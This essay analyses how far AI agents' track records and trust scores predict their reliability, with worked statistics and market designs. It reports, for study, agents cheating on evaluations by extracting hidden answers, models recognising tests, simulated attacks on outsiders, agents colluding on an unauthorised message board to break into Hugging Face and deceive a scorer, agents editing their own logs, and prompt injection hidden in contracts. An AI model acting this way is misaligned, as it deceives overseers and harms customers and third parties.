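An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 1 in 20 chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure, so 300 clean tasks don't comfortably rule out a 1% failure rate. One failure in *n* tasks raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. After one failure, an oracle would therefore need about 47,000 tasks in total to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000.

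Rare failures matter when they are expensive. Suppose a mistranslated liability clause would cost the company $100,000. One such mistake in 20,000 jobs would cost an average of $5 a job, which cancels the company's gain from a good translation. Ruling out that failure rate would take 60,000 tests without such a mistake, at a cost of $1.2 million. Nobody will spend that to test a translator that charges $20 a job, so its profile can't support a claim about mistakes this rare.

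The rule of three gives an upper bound, not an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and recommends using all the available information: "It is better to be candid than conservative." If comparable agents fail about once in 1,000 jobs, a buyer could start from a prior equivalent to 1,000 imaginary jobs with one failure. After 300 clean jobs, the estimated failure rate would be 1 in 1,300, and the upper bound would be about 0.23% instead of the rule of three's 1%. This is a sensible use of background knowledge, but more than three-quarters of the evidence behind the new bound comes from other agents.

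### Small jobs and large ones

An agent's record on small jobs may be a poor predictor of its performance on large ones, even if its operator is honest. Suppose an agent charges $1 a page and gets each page right 99% of the time. Its success rate on one-page documents is 99%. A customer with a 500-page contract pays $500, and if mistakes on different pages are independent, the chance that all 500 pages are right is 0.99^500, or less than 1%.

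Larger jobs also give an agent's operator more to gain by cheating. Suppose a seller makes a profit of 10 cents on each $1 job and would make $50 on a $500 job. It completes 100 small jobs honestly, which brings its beta-model mean to 0.99. A new customer then pays $500 in advance and the seller delivers nothing. Cheating brings in $450 more than doing the work, as much as the profit on another 4,500 small jobs. The seller may have been just as willing to cheat from the start, but cheating on a $1 job would have gained it only 90 cents.

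An oracle could weight each job by its value:

| Measure | Before the $500 job | After the $500 job |
|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs completed | 100 of 100 (100%) | 100 of 101 (99%) |
| Share of money honestly earned | $100 of $100 (100%) | $100 of $600 (17%) |
| Jobs above $100 completed | No record | 0 of 1 |

Weighting the success rate by job value protects the seller's second victim, who would otherwise see a rate of 99%. The first victim sees 100% with or without weighting, because the seller hasn't cheated yet. A breakdown by job size would show the first victim that the seller has never completed a job above $100.

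With such a breakdown, the seller would have to complete several $500 jobs before attempting a larger fraud. That takes more time and skill, unless the seller fakes the jobs by hiring itself. With a 5% escrow fee, ten fake $500 jobs would cost the seller $250 in fees, which is worthwhile if it plans to steal $5,000.

Weighting jobs by value can also hide poor work on small jobs. A seller with one successful $500 job and 50 failed $1 jobs would score 91%. An oracle should therefore publish the number of jobs and failures in each size range instead of a single percentage.

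### What counts as success

The meaning of a record also depends on which results the oracle counts as successes. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, ran into this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR usually summarises such tests as a 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is an estimate of how long a person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time, not how long the agent can keep running.

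GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task prohibits. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts:

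| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR also believes the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a cheating rate measured in one setting may not apply in another. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says this requirement did not change its conclusions, but cautions against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

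METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, and this is the most useful choice for most buyers. A program that passes its tests because the agent found the answers may not work when the customer runs it. But counting cheating as failure can underestimate what the agent could do under closer supervision, since the agent might have solved some of the same tasks properly.

Even a simple success rate depends on how the oracle counts prohibited shortcuts. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 jobs properly, passes 20 by a prohibited shortcut and fails the other 20. Its success rate is 60% if shortcuts count as failures, 75% if the oracle discards them and 80% if they count as successes. A buyer who needs an 80% success rate to break even must know which method the oracle used. The oracle can avoid the ambiguity by publishing all three counts.

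### Tests that the agent can recognise

Test results predict how an agent will behave in ordinary work only if it behaves the same way when tested. Even if the oracle poses as a customer, the agent may recognise a test from its content, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction. Guessing would score 0.5. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company. The paper also cites Anthropic's report that explicit awareness of testing in Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning rose from 20% to 80% during training.

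Conventional tests can be even easier to spot. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify complete records of its own work. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions, seemed to explain most of the difference.

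Suppose the translation agent does good work 95% of the time when it recognises a test and 70% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 90% of the oracle's tests, its expected test score is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.70, or 92.5%. This is close to its actual result of 46 out of 50 (92%). Customers, however, would get good work only 70% of the time, well below the buyer's break-even point. Another thousand tests of the same kind would reduce the uncertainty around 92.5% but would not bring the estimate closer to 70%.

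This example assumes that an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who compared how often models comply with requests when they appear to be under observation and when they don't. The difference was above 1% in only five of 25 models. The paper also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that openly expressed awareness had little effect on behaviour. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that test prompts could be distinguished from real ones using the internal activity of each of the six models it examined.

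*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) shows how evaluation awareness can make a good result hard to interpret. The researchers, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, placed eight models in 100 simulated security exercises. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack against someone outside the exercise in 60% of runs, while three later Anthropic models did so in 1% or fewer.

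The researchers can't tell how much of this apparently large improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs, and the later models did so much more often. If an oracle published only the attack rates, buyers wouldn't have the information they need to interpret them.

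Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted an attack in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might have been more careful if it had believed the targets were real. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, so the result is a warning, but 32% may not be a good estimate of how often the model would attack in practice.

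Questioning an agent is a poor substitute for observing its actions and can make it look much safer than it is. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated a real incident in which Mythos 5 had attacked an outsider, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person. When asked, the model increasingly acknowledged that an attack would cause real harm. When it resumed the task instead of answering questions, it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 additions.

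An oracle can reduce these problems by using ordinary customers' jobs as tests, with the customers' permission, and sending those jobs through ordinary accounts. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that if tests and real use involve the same mix of tasks, anything suspicious about the tasks will make an agent equally suspicious in both, so the tests remain a reasonable guide to real use. The oracle still has to hide other signs of a test, such as an account that sends documents only on the day before a new score appears.

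### Instructions hidden in the work

Instructions hidden in a document (prompt injection) can turn an agent with an excellent record against its customer. Suppose the customer asks the agent to translate a contract that the other side drafted. The other side may benefit if the translation softens an obligation, and it could hide an instruction to do that in the contract.

Suppose one contract in 10,000 contains hidden instructions and the agent always follows them. The agent has a 97% chance of never meeting such a contract in 300 jobs. The rule of three then correctly gives a failure rate of at most about 1% on ordinary contracts, but the agent will fail every time a hostile drafter sends it a contract with hidden instructions. A success rate depends on which documents the agent happened to receive, and an attacker can choose one that the agent would rarely receive by chance.

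Success on ordinary jobs is poor evidence that an agent can resist hijacking. The oracle should put hidden instructions in some of its own test documents and report the results as a separate entry. If the agent resists all 50 attempts, attacks of the same kind could still succeed up to 6% of the time, by the rule of three. An attacker whose attempts succeed 2% of the time has a 64% chance of getting through at least once in 50 tries. Attackers can also invent new methods, and testing old attacks, however many, can't put a limit on how often a new one will succeed.

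### Agents that fail together

A company might hire a second agent to check the first agent's translations. If each misses a serious error in 2% of contracts, and they err independently, both will miss one in only 0.04% of contracts. But if both run on the same model, and half of each agent's failures come from a flaw in that model, both will fail in about 1% of contracts, 25 times as often.

The two agents' profiles each show a 98% success rate whether the agents fail on the same contracts or on different ones. To show how much their failures overlap, an oracle would have to send both agents the same test jobs and publish how often both failed.

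A buyer also cannot simply add up the clean records of agents that share a model. Ten such agents with 300 clean jobs each have completed 3,000 jobs, but if they all received similar documents, none may have received the kind that triggers a flaw they share. When that kind arrives, all ten could fail on the same day. Nearly all the prominent agents in the AI Agent Index depend on three families of models, so agents from different operators may share flaws too.

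### What a profile could have shown before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of security tasks, and intended each to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

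No buyer could have looked up a profile for most of these agents, because about 95% of them ran an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The other 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. On 26 June, about two weeks before the attack, METR had published its findings on that model's cheating.

METR had also reported in June that OpenAI had shared incidents in which the model tried to deceive people, get round restrictions or have another copy conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A profile with a separate entry for keeping to the rules of a task would therefore have contained a clear warning, which a single score for software ability might have hidden. However, even the best public profile would have supported only a general prediction that the model was likely to cheat, not the much more specific prediction that hundreds of agents would break into another company.

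The benchmark included impossible tasks, which ordinary records may not cover. The benchmark paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the way the task requires. According to METR, the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. A record made up only of jobs the agent could finish would be little help in predicting what it does when it can't finish one. An oracle could easily test this by sending the translation agent a contract with an illegible page and checking whether it reports the problem or invents the missing text.

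The agents also influenced each other, which tests of one agent at a time can't measure. The 700 attackers were at most a few percent of all the agents launched. But of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. An average over all the agents would have hidden how strongly their behaviour depended on reaching the board.

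In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they tended to help their peers. As in hijacking, messages encountered during a job redirected the agents, though no outside attacker had planted them. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might have contributed. If so, a tendency that would score well for teamwork in a trust profile became dangerous in this setting.

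The incident is strong evidence that agents can fail together, but not that a shared model was the only cause. The agents also had similar tasks, used the same infrastructure and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's investigation doesn't separate the effects of these factors.

The most specific warning signs appeared inside OpenAI. Agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to an internal system that many of them shared, and their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations and replaced the system, then let experiments resume on 7 July. A trust profile could have included these events only if OpenAI had disclosed them. METR's investigation didn't cover the incidents in training, so it doesn't establish how clearly those incidents pointed to the attack or who understood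 this at the time.

METR's account also has limits. Its investigators, who included a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and couldn't read every transcript, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse the records. They found that it often uncritically accepted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. An oracle that uses the same model to do the work and check it has the same problem.

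In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents also made small changes to the records of their own actions. Most of the reasons in this section apply even when every entry in a profile is true, but an agent that can edit its own log can also make entries false.

### What records do predict

Records still have some use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI provide good evidence that past behaviour predicts routine behaviour, though for chatbots rather than independent agents. They took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. They used the results as forecasts and compared them with the model's behaviour after release.

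Across 60 comparisons, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three model releases, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. A buyer could use them to distinguish common failures from rare ones, but not to determine whether an agent fails in 1% of jobs or 3%.

An even simpler method, which assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model, gave forecasts for GPT-5.4 that were about as good overall. But the simulation was more accurate for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. An old record can therefore remain informative after an upgrade, at least when the developer and the product stay the same, but it is least reliable when the upgrade changes behaviour substantially.

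The researchers' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. They predicted that the model would use a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but it did so in 35.2. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the test system and the live one. The researchers acknowledge that a disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. By the rule of three, if a million conversations contain no failures, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in a million.

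Outside oracles don't have OpenAI's private conversations, but they may not need them. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection of older conversations, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Both figures come from OpenAI's study of its own models, and one of its models graded the results, so an independent replication would be valuable.

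A record is likely to be a good guide to the next job under these conditions:

- The agent is the same version, and the job resembles the recorded ones in type, length and value.
- The record is long enough to rule out the failure rate that would matter to the buyer.
- The oracle counted as successes only results that the buyer would accept.
- The agent had no easy way to tell which jobs were tests.
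- Nobody who would benefit from a failure controls what the agent reads.
- The operator has no more to gain from cheating on this job than on earlier ones.

A record of 46 successes out of 50 is useful evidence if the company wants a $20 translation of an ordinary Spanish contract that it drafted itself, provided that the tests were well disguised and the company could tolerate a rare mistake. The same record is weak evidence about a $500 job to translate a long contract drafted by the other side.

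## Deciding whether to rely on an agent

A buyer who has weighed an agent's record still has to decide whether the record is good enough for the job at hand. Let *B* be what the buyer gains if the agent succeeds, *L* what it loses if the agent fails, and *p* the probability of success. The average result of relying on the agent is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is positive when

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*)

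For the $20 translation, *B* is $5 and *L* is $20, so the threshold is 20/25, or 0.80. If a bad translation would also make the company miss a deadline and pay an $80 penalty, *L* becomes $100 and the threshold rises to 100/105, or about 0.95. The agent hasn't changed, but the company can now tolerate only one failure in 21 jobs instead of one in five.

The rule already appears in the sociologist James Coleman's 1990 model, in which the decision to trust depends on the expected gain and loss. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* describes how recruiters for network marketing schemes change people's perception of both, for example by presenting the drawback of recruiting friends and family as a benefit. A seller's agent could try the same thing, so a buyer should set *B* and *L* before it reads the offer.

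### The mean or the lower bound

The beta model gave different estimates for two agents that had both succeeded 90% of the time:

| | 9 successes in 10 jobs | 900 successes in 1,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 5% lower bound | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Average result if *L* is $20 | Gain of $0.83 | Gain of $2.48 |
| Average result if *L* is $100 | Loss of $12.50 | Loss of $5.58 |

When *L* is $20, the agent with the short record passes the 0.80 threshold on its mean but not on its lower bound, while the agent with the long record passes on both. When *L* is $100, neither agent passes on either measure. More testing is unlikely to help the agent with the long record, because its 1,000 jobs already show that it fails too often for this purpose.

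For a single purchase that the buyer can afford to lose, the mean is the right test. Doubt about the agent's true success rate doesn't change the average result, so a buyer who rejects the first agent gives up 83 cents on average. Requiring agents to pass on the lower bound also shuts out newcomers. Even ten successes in ten jobs give a lower bound of only 0.76, which is too low to pass. A new agent that never fails needs 13 jobs to pass on its lower bound, but only four on its mean.

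The lower bound is a better test when one estimate decides many purchases at once. If the company sends 500 contracts to the first agent on the same day, it gains about $417 on average. But if the agent's true rate is 0.64, the company loses about $2,000 and can't stop after the first few failures. Sending ten contracts first would be better still. The lower bound is also a better test when a loss would ruin the buyer, who couldn't count on later gains to make up for it.

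Caution is also sensible when a buyer picks the best of many short records. Suppose forty translators each do good work 75% of the time and have each done ten jobs. About ten of them will have at least nine successes by luck, and a buyer who hires one of those ten will lose $1.25 a job on average. A buyer who uses the lower bound would reject all forty, since no agent can pass with only ten jobs. An oracle with good data on the whole market could instead correct for luck through the prior.

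### Changing the stakes

A buyer can also change *B* and *L* instead of looking for more evidence about *p*. These are some options for the $20 translation:

| Arrangement | Gain if good | Loss if bad | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment in advance | $5 | $20 | 0.80 |
| One-tenth of the job for $2 | $0.50 | $2 | 0.80 |
| Escrow with a $1 fee, buyer spots all bad work | $4 | $1 | 0.20 |
| Escrow with a $1 fee, buyer spots half of bad work | $4 | $11 on average | 0.73 |
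| Seller's deposit pays the buyer $15 after a failure | $5 | $5 | 0.50 |
| Insurance with a $3 premium | $2 | $3 | 0.60 |

A smaller first order doesn't lower the threshold, because the gain shrinks along with the loss. *Towards Machines that Trust* (2023) proves a similar result for a game in which one player gives money to another, the money multiplies, and the second player may return a share of it. If neither the chance of a return nor the share returned depends on the amount given, the first player should give everything or nothing.

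A small order helps a company learn whether a new translator is reliable. Suppose half of all new translators do good work 95% of the time and the other half are frauds who never deliver. A $2 trial loses 81 cents on average, but a success rules out a fraud, and each later $20 job then gains $3.75 on average. If the company has ten more contracts, the trial is worth about $17 on average, after subtracting the expected loss on the trial itself. A trial won't catch a fraud who does small jobs honestly to win a large one.

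Escrow protects buyers only when they can recognise bad work in time. Someone also has to settle disputes when a buyer rejects good work to avoid paying.

A deposit reduces the buyer's loss only if the buyer receives the money, though a penalty the buyer doesn't receive can still raise *p* by deterring cheats. According to *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026), a screening mechanism helps only once it costs agents more than they gain by overstating their abilities.

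Insurance lowers the threshold but usually lowers the average gain too. With an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the buyer gains $2.50 on average without insurance and $1.50 with the $3 policy. Insurance also can't make relying on an agent worthwhile if the buyer would lose money on average without it. To cover a $100 loss that happens 10% of the time, an insurer would have to charge at least $10, which is more than the company gains from the translation.

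Checking the finished work can make such a job worthwhile. *Maestro Order* (2026), which describes software for coordinating AI models, gives the rule that passing a check multiplies the odds that the work is correct by the checker's likelihood ratio, which is the chance that the checker passes good work divided by the chance that it passes bad work. If the agent is right 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1. A checker that passes 95% of good translations and 10% of bad ones has a ratio of 9.5, so a translation that passes has odds of 85.5 to 1, or a 98.8% chance of being correct.

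In the example with the $80 penalty, the company would discard any translation that failed the check and lose only the $20 price. On average, it would gain about 58 cents instead of losing $5.50, before the cost of the check. That leaves very little to pay a bilingual reviewer. Checking works best for tasks such as programming, where running a test can cost much less than writing the code. The calculation assumes that the checker can catch the kinds of errors the agent tends to overlook.

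Finally, the buyer can limit what the agent can access. If the translator has access to all the company's documents and a leak would cost $10,000, the threshold is 0.9995. If the company sends only the one contract, and it isn't confidential, the threshold returns to 0.80. *Intelligent AI Delegation* notes that jobs needing little background information are easier to give to less trusted agents. It also distinguishes actions that people can undo, such as drafting an email, from those they can't, such as sending it. A company could let an agent draft emails freely but have an employee send them.

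### AgentValve: trust as limited capacity

These measures protect one buyer at a time. AgentValve, an October 2026 design by Zhang and colleagues, limits the total that honest buyers can have at risk with dishonest sellers at any moment.

AgentValve represents trust as a network of one-way links, each with a capacity in dollars or another currency. A payment can go ahead only if links with enough unused capacity connect the buyer to the seller. Suppose the company trusts a law firm's agent for up to $50, and that agent trusts the translator for up to $30:

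1. The company asks to pay the translator $20. Both links have room, so a program on the blockchain transfers the money and reserves $20 of capacity on each link.
2. The link from the law firm's agent to the translator now has $10 left. Another $20 payment over that link has to wait.
3. If the company reports good work, the program releases both reservations and creates a direct link from the company to the translator with a capacity of $20.
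4. If the company reports bad work, the program permanently removes $20 from both links. The law firm's agent can then support only $10 of payments to this translator.
5. If the company reports nothing before the deadline, the program releases the reservations and creates no new link.

The payment itself goes straight to the seller. The links determine only whether the program allows it.

Creating more Sybil identities doesn't help a cheat, because every path from an honest buyer to a dishonest seller must include a link from an honest agent to a dishonest one. The total capacity of those links limits the total amount at risk. If there are two such links of $10 each, honest buyers can have at most $20 at risk, whether the cheat has four identities or 10,000. The cheat can give those identities millions of dollars of trust in each other without raising that limit. By contrast, Xiong and colleagues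 found that a forged rating on ERC-8004 typically costs less than six cents.

A new seller gets its first capacity from members called TrustRoots, by paying a non-refundable fee for a link of the same size. A cheat must therefore pay $20 before it can steal $20 through that link. Honest newcomers pay the fee too, so it is another form of the dues they owe because names are easy to replace. But an honest seller can reuse its capacity after every successful job, while a cheat loses capacity whenever a buyer reports bad work.

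Zhang and colleagues tested the limit on simulated networks and on one built from Ethereum payments between owners of registered agents. They marked part of each network as dishonest and attached up to 10,000 Sybil identities to it. The amount at risk stayed the same under AgentValve, but it grew in proportion to the number of identities under two comparison rules, one adding up positive ratings and the other the value of rated transactions.

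This result confirms that the program follows the proof, but it adds little evidence about real markets. The researchers fixed the capacity crossing the line, which a real cheat would try to increase. They also had no ratings from real use, so they treated every past payment in the Ethereum network as if the payer had been satisfied.

A common payment over a single link costs about $0.04 to $0.21 in blockchain fees, roughly three times as much as an ordinary token transfer. The buyer's report costs a few cents more. A path of eight links costs about $0.11 to $0.56. These fees are small for a $20 translation but too high for an agent that buys data at one cent a request.

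Coverage may be a bigger obstacle at first. In the Ethereum network, paths connected only 1.8% of possible pairs of buyers and sellers. Even among connected pairs, AgentValve allowed half the payments under the loosest limits tested, mostly because the links were too small. In a simulated network of 8,192 agents with more and larger links, it allowed all the payments.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the TrustRoots are honest. A new buyer with no trust links of its own can make its first payment through a TrustRoot. If that TrustRoot is dishonest, the payment may never cross a link from an honest agent to a dishonest one, and the proven limit on losses no longer applies. Kamvar and colleagues' EigenTrust method likewise depends on its pre-trusted members being honest.

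AgentValve also limits the amount at risk at one moment, not the total that cheats can steal over time. If a seller does good work for 20 buyers at $20 each, the buyers' reports create $400 of new links, and the seller can then cheat all 20. Buyers have to notice bad work before the deadline. If the company can't tell that a translation is wrong, it won't report the problem, and AgentValve will free the capacity, which the seller can then use to cheat another buyer.

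Dishonest buyers can also do damage by paying honest sellers and then reporting bad work. Capping the length of paths limits the damage. If a path can have at most six links, each dollar that dishonest buyers pay to honest agents can destroy at most $5 of honest capacity. But this calculation ignores refunds, so the attack could cost less than the amount paid.

### Attesting an action instead of an agent

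A buyer could also ask for evidence about one particular action. In the design that *Governing Actions, Not Agents* proposed in June 2026, an agent can plan as it likes but can't carry out designated high-risk actions on its own authority. Suppose a company's payment agent wants to send $50,000 to a supplier:

1. The agent declares the payment to a control service, which issues a random identifier and lists the facts that need confirmation.
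2. The agent collects a signed statement about each fact from a separate source. The warehouse confirms that the goods arrived, the purchasing department confirms that the invoice matches the order, and the bank confirms that the account belongs to the supplier. Each signature covers the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The control service checks the signatures, the identifier and the expiry times, and makes sure that no statement is missing. It then applies a fixed rule and refuses the payment unless the rule allows it.
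4. If the rule allows the payment, the service makes it or gives the agent permission for that payment alone, and records the decision in a log that reveals tampering.

The agent can't forge a statement because it doesn't have the signing keys, and it can't reuse last week's statements because they carry a different identifier. The statements also need to describe the action precisely. In the paper's software release example, the statement confirms that tests passed but doesn't name the version tested. A real system would have to ensure that every source had checked the same version or, in the payment example, the same amount and account.

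For an irreversible transfer, this evidence is much more useful than a score for the agent. Suppose paying the supplier now earns a $500 discount, while paying a fraud loses $50,000. The threshold is then 0.99. The agent would need about 300 payments without a failure before its lower bound reached that, and even a perfect record wouldn't show whether today's invoice is genuine. If 2% of requested payments are wrong, the company loses $510 per request on average. If the three confirmations stop 95% of the wrong payments and none of the right ones, it gains about $440 instead, before the cost of the checks.

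For the $20 translation, the score is more useful. Separate sources could confirm that the price is within budget and that the contract isn't confidential, but nobody can confirm the quality of a translation that doesn't exist yet. Three checks at 50 cents each would also use up half of the company's $3 average gain. The paper acknowledges that its method may cost too much for routine operations.

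The design has other limits. A signed statement may still be false, and the facts can change before it expires. An agent could also split a harmful plan into steps that each pass the checks. The company must decide in advance which actions need confirmation. So far, the design is only a proof of concept. A company can combine the two approaches by using scores to choose a supplier and requiring confirmations before it releases a large payment.

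### When a score replaces checking

A buyer has good reason to check reliable agents less. Suppose a check costs $2 and catches 90% of bad translations, each of which would otherwise cause an $80 penalty. If the agent fails 10% of the time, a check saves $7.20 on average, which is more than it costs. If the agent fails 1% of the time, a check saves only 72 cents, which is less than it costs. But people or agents may reduce their checking by more than the evidence justifies.

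For example, suppose a company checks all 1,000 of its translations and misses ten of the 100 bad ones. It then switches to a better agent with a displayed score of 0.95, and its staff start checking only one translation in five. The new agent makes only 50 bad translations out of 1,000, but the staff catch nine and miss 41, about four times as many as before.

Researchers saw a similar pattern in other kinds of automation long before AI agents. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes complacency as an explanation for why people miss more of a system's failures as it becomes more reliable. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), US accident investigators named complacency as a major factor in the first death they investigated that involved a self-driving vehicle.

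The evidence on displayed labels and scores is more mixed. In interviews for *Verified, not generated* (2026), students described relying on an "expert-verified" label on AI study materials instead of checking the materials themselves. The paper warns that such a label can keep reassuring people after the checking behind it has become careless. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who briefly tried an AI research tool said they would accept its summaries without further checks. Both findings are self-reported, and what people do may differ.

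Accurate information can also improve people's decisions. In a lie-detection experiment, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants could replace their own guess with an AI adviser's. When told how accurate the adviser was, they relied less on the weaker advisers, but their reliance on the best one did not change. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment with an AI that was right 75% of the time, the way its advice was presented affected how often people agreed with it but not how well they distinguished good advice from bad.

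These results are compatible because an accuracy figure can help people choose between advisers without showing which of an adviser's answers are wrong. A trust score has the same limitation, since a score of 0.95 describes the agent and not the particular translation a user is reading. None of these experiments tested a trust oracle's scores. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) also notes that the studies it reviewed don't directly test whether trust makes people check less in everyday chatbot use.

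AI agents also check less when they trust a source. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) describes a game in which an agent could pay a coin to check a partner's answer or risk a fatal mistake. Agents checked far less when their partner had always been right than when it had no history, though a single early failure largely prevented this drop in checking. Trust labels can have a similar effect to experience. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) swapped the trust labels on sources and left the text unchanged. When the swap raised a source's label, every model became more confident and searched less for further evidence.

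Proving that a label is genuine can make this problem worse. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested coordinating agents that assigned work to four subagents, one of which had a harmful goal. When another subagent contradicted the harmful advice, the coordinating agent still acted on that advice in 72% of cases on average. When the researchers added proof that each subagent's displayed identity was genuine, the score for harm at the end of the task rose from 17.6 to 24.1 in one software environment, from 20.6 to 23.4 in another and from 16.7 to 16.9 in the third.

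This test used only one coordinating model, and the last increase is negligible. The labels also described which model a subagent ran on, not how well it had performed. Still, the result suggests that a valid attestation can make an agent more influential without improving its advice. Hiding the labels improved most of Mao and colleagues' measures but reduced the final harm in only one of the three environments.

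A company can test whether its purchasing agent overvalues a score. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) proposes finding the extra price at which a shopping agent chooses an endorsed product only half the time. The company could offer its agent two identical translators, one with a score of 0.90 and the other with 0.95. The higher score is worth $1.25 on a translation worth $25, so an agent that will pay $6 more is relying on it too heavily. Instructions may help correct this. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) had a small OpenAI model choose between Amazon sellers, and the model tended to favour high ratings. When told to put price first, it chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48%.

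The company should also keep checking a random share of the work, whatever the score. If the agent starts failing half the time, and the company checks one translation in ten and catches 90% of the bad ones it checks, it will find the first error after about 22 jobs on average. If an action is hard to undo, the company has to check it before the agent acts. In tests by Mao and colleagues, harmful advice still spread in 13% of tasks when the coordinating agent corrected its decision before the first action, but in 57% when it did so afterwards.

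### When many buyers leave at once

A shared score can also make buyers act together. Suppose 1,000 buyers use the same oracle and the same threshold of 0.80, and the translation agent's score falls from 0.81 to 0.79. Each buyer's average result changes only from a gain of 25 cents to a loss of 25 cents, and the drop in score may be due to chance. But all 1,000 buyers leave, and the operator loses all its income. The agent then has no new jobs to improve its record.

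The buyers may suffer as well. If each of them needs one translation an hour and the next-best agent can handle only 200 an hour, 800 buyers will have to wait or accept something worse. If the oracle has found a flaw in a model that many agents share, the alternatives may lose their scores at the same time.

There is no known measured case of this in a market for agents. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who removed links from their trust networks to see how many pairs of agents would lose their connection. In the Ethereum network, removing the most central link disconnected 12% of the connected pairs, whereas removing a random link disconnected 0.3% on average. Removing the five most central links disconnected 30%. In a simulated network with many more alternative paths, removing the most central 1% of links disconnected only 0.5% of the connected pairs. The test did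 not measure how buyers react to a score, but it suggests that depending on a few central parties makes a market fragile.

Buyers are right to leave together when an agent has broken down or a thief has stolen its key. When a statistical score falls slightly, they can respond gradually, by moving to escrow or smaller orders before they stop buying. They can also set separate thresholds for leaving and returning, such as leaving below 0.78 and returning above 0.82, so that random changes around 0.80 don't make them leave and return repeatedly. Buyers who calculate thresholds from their own gains and losses will also tend to leave at different times. A buyer that can't tolerate an interruption should keep a second supplier whose agent runs on a different model, and give it enough work to check that it still performs well.
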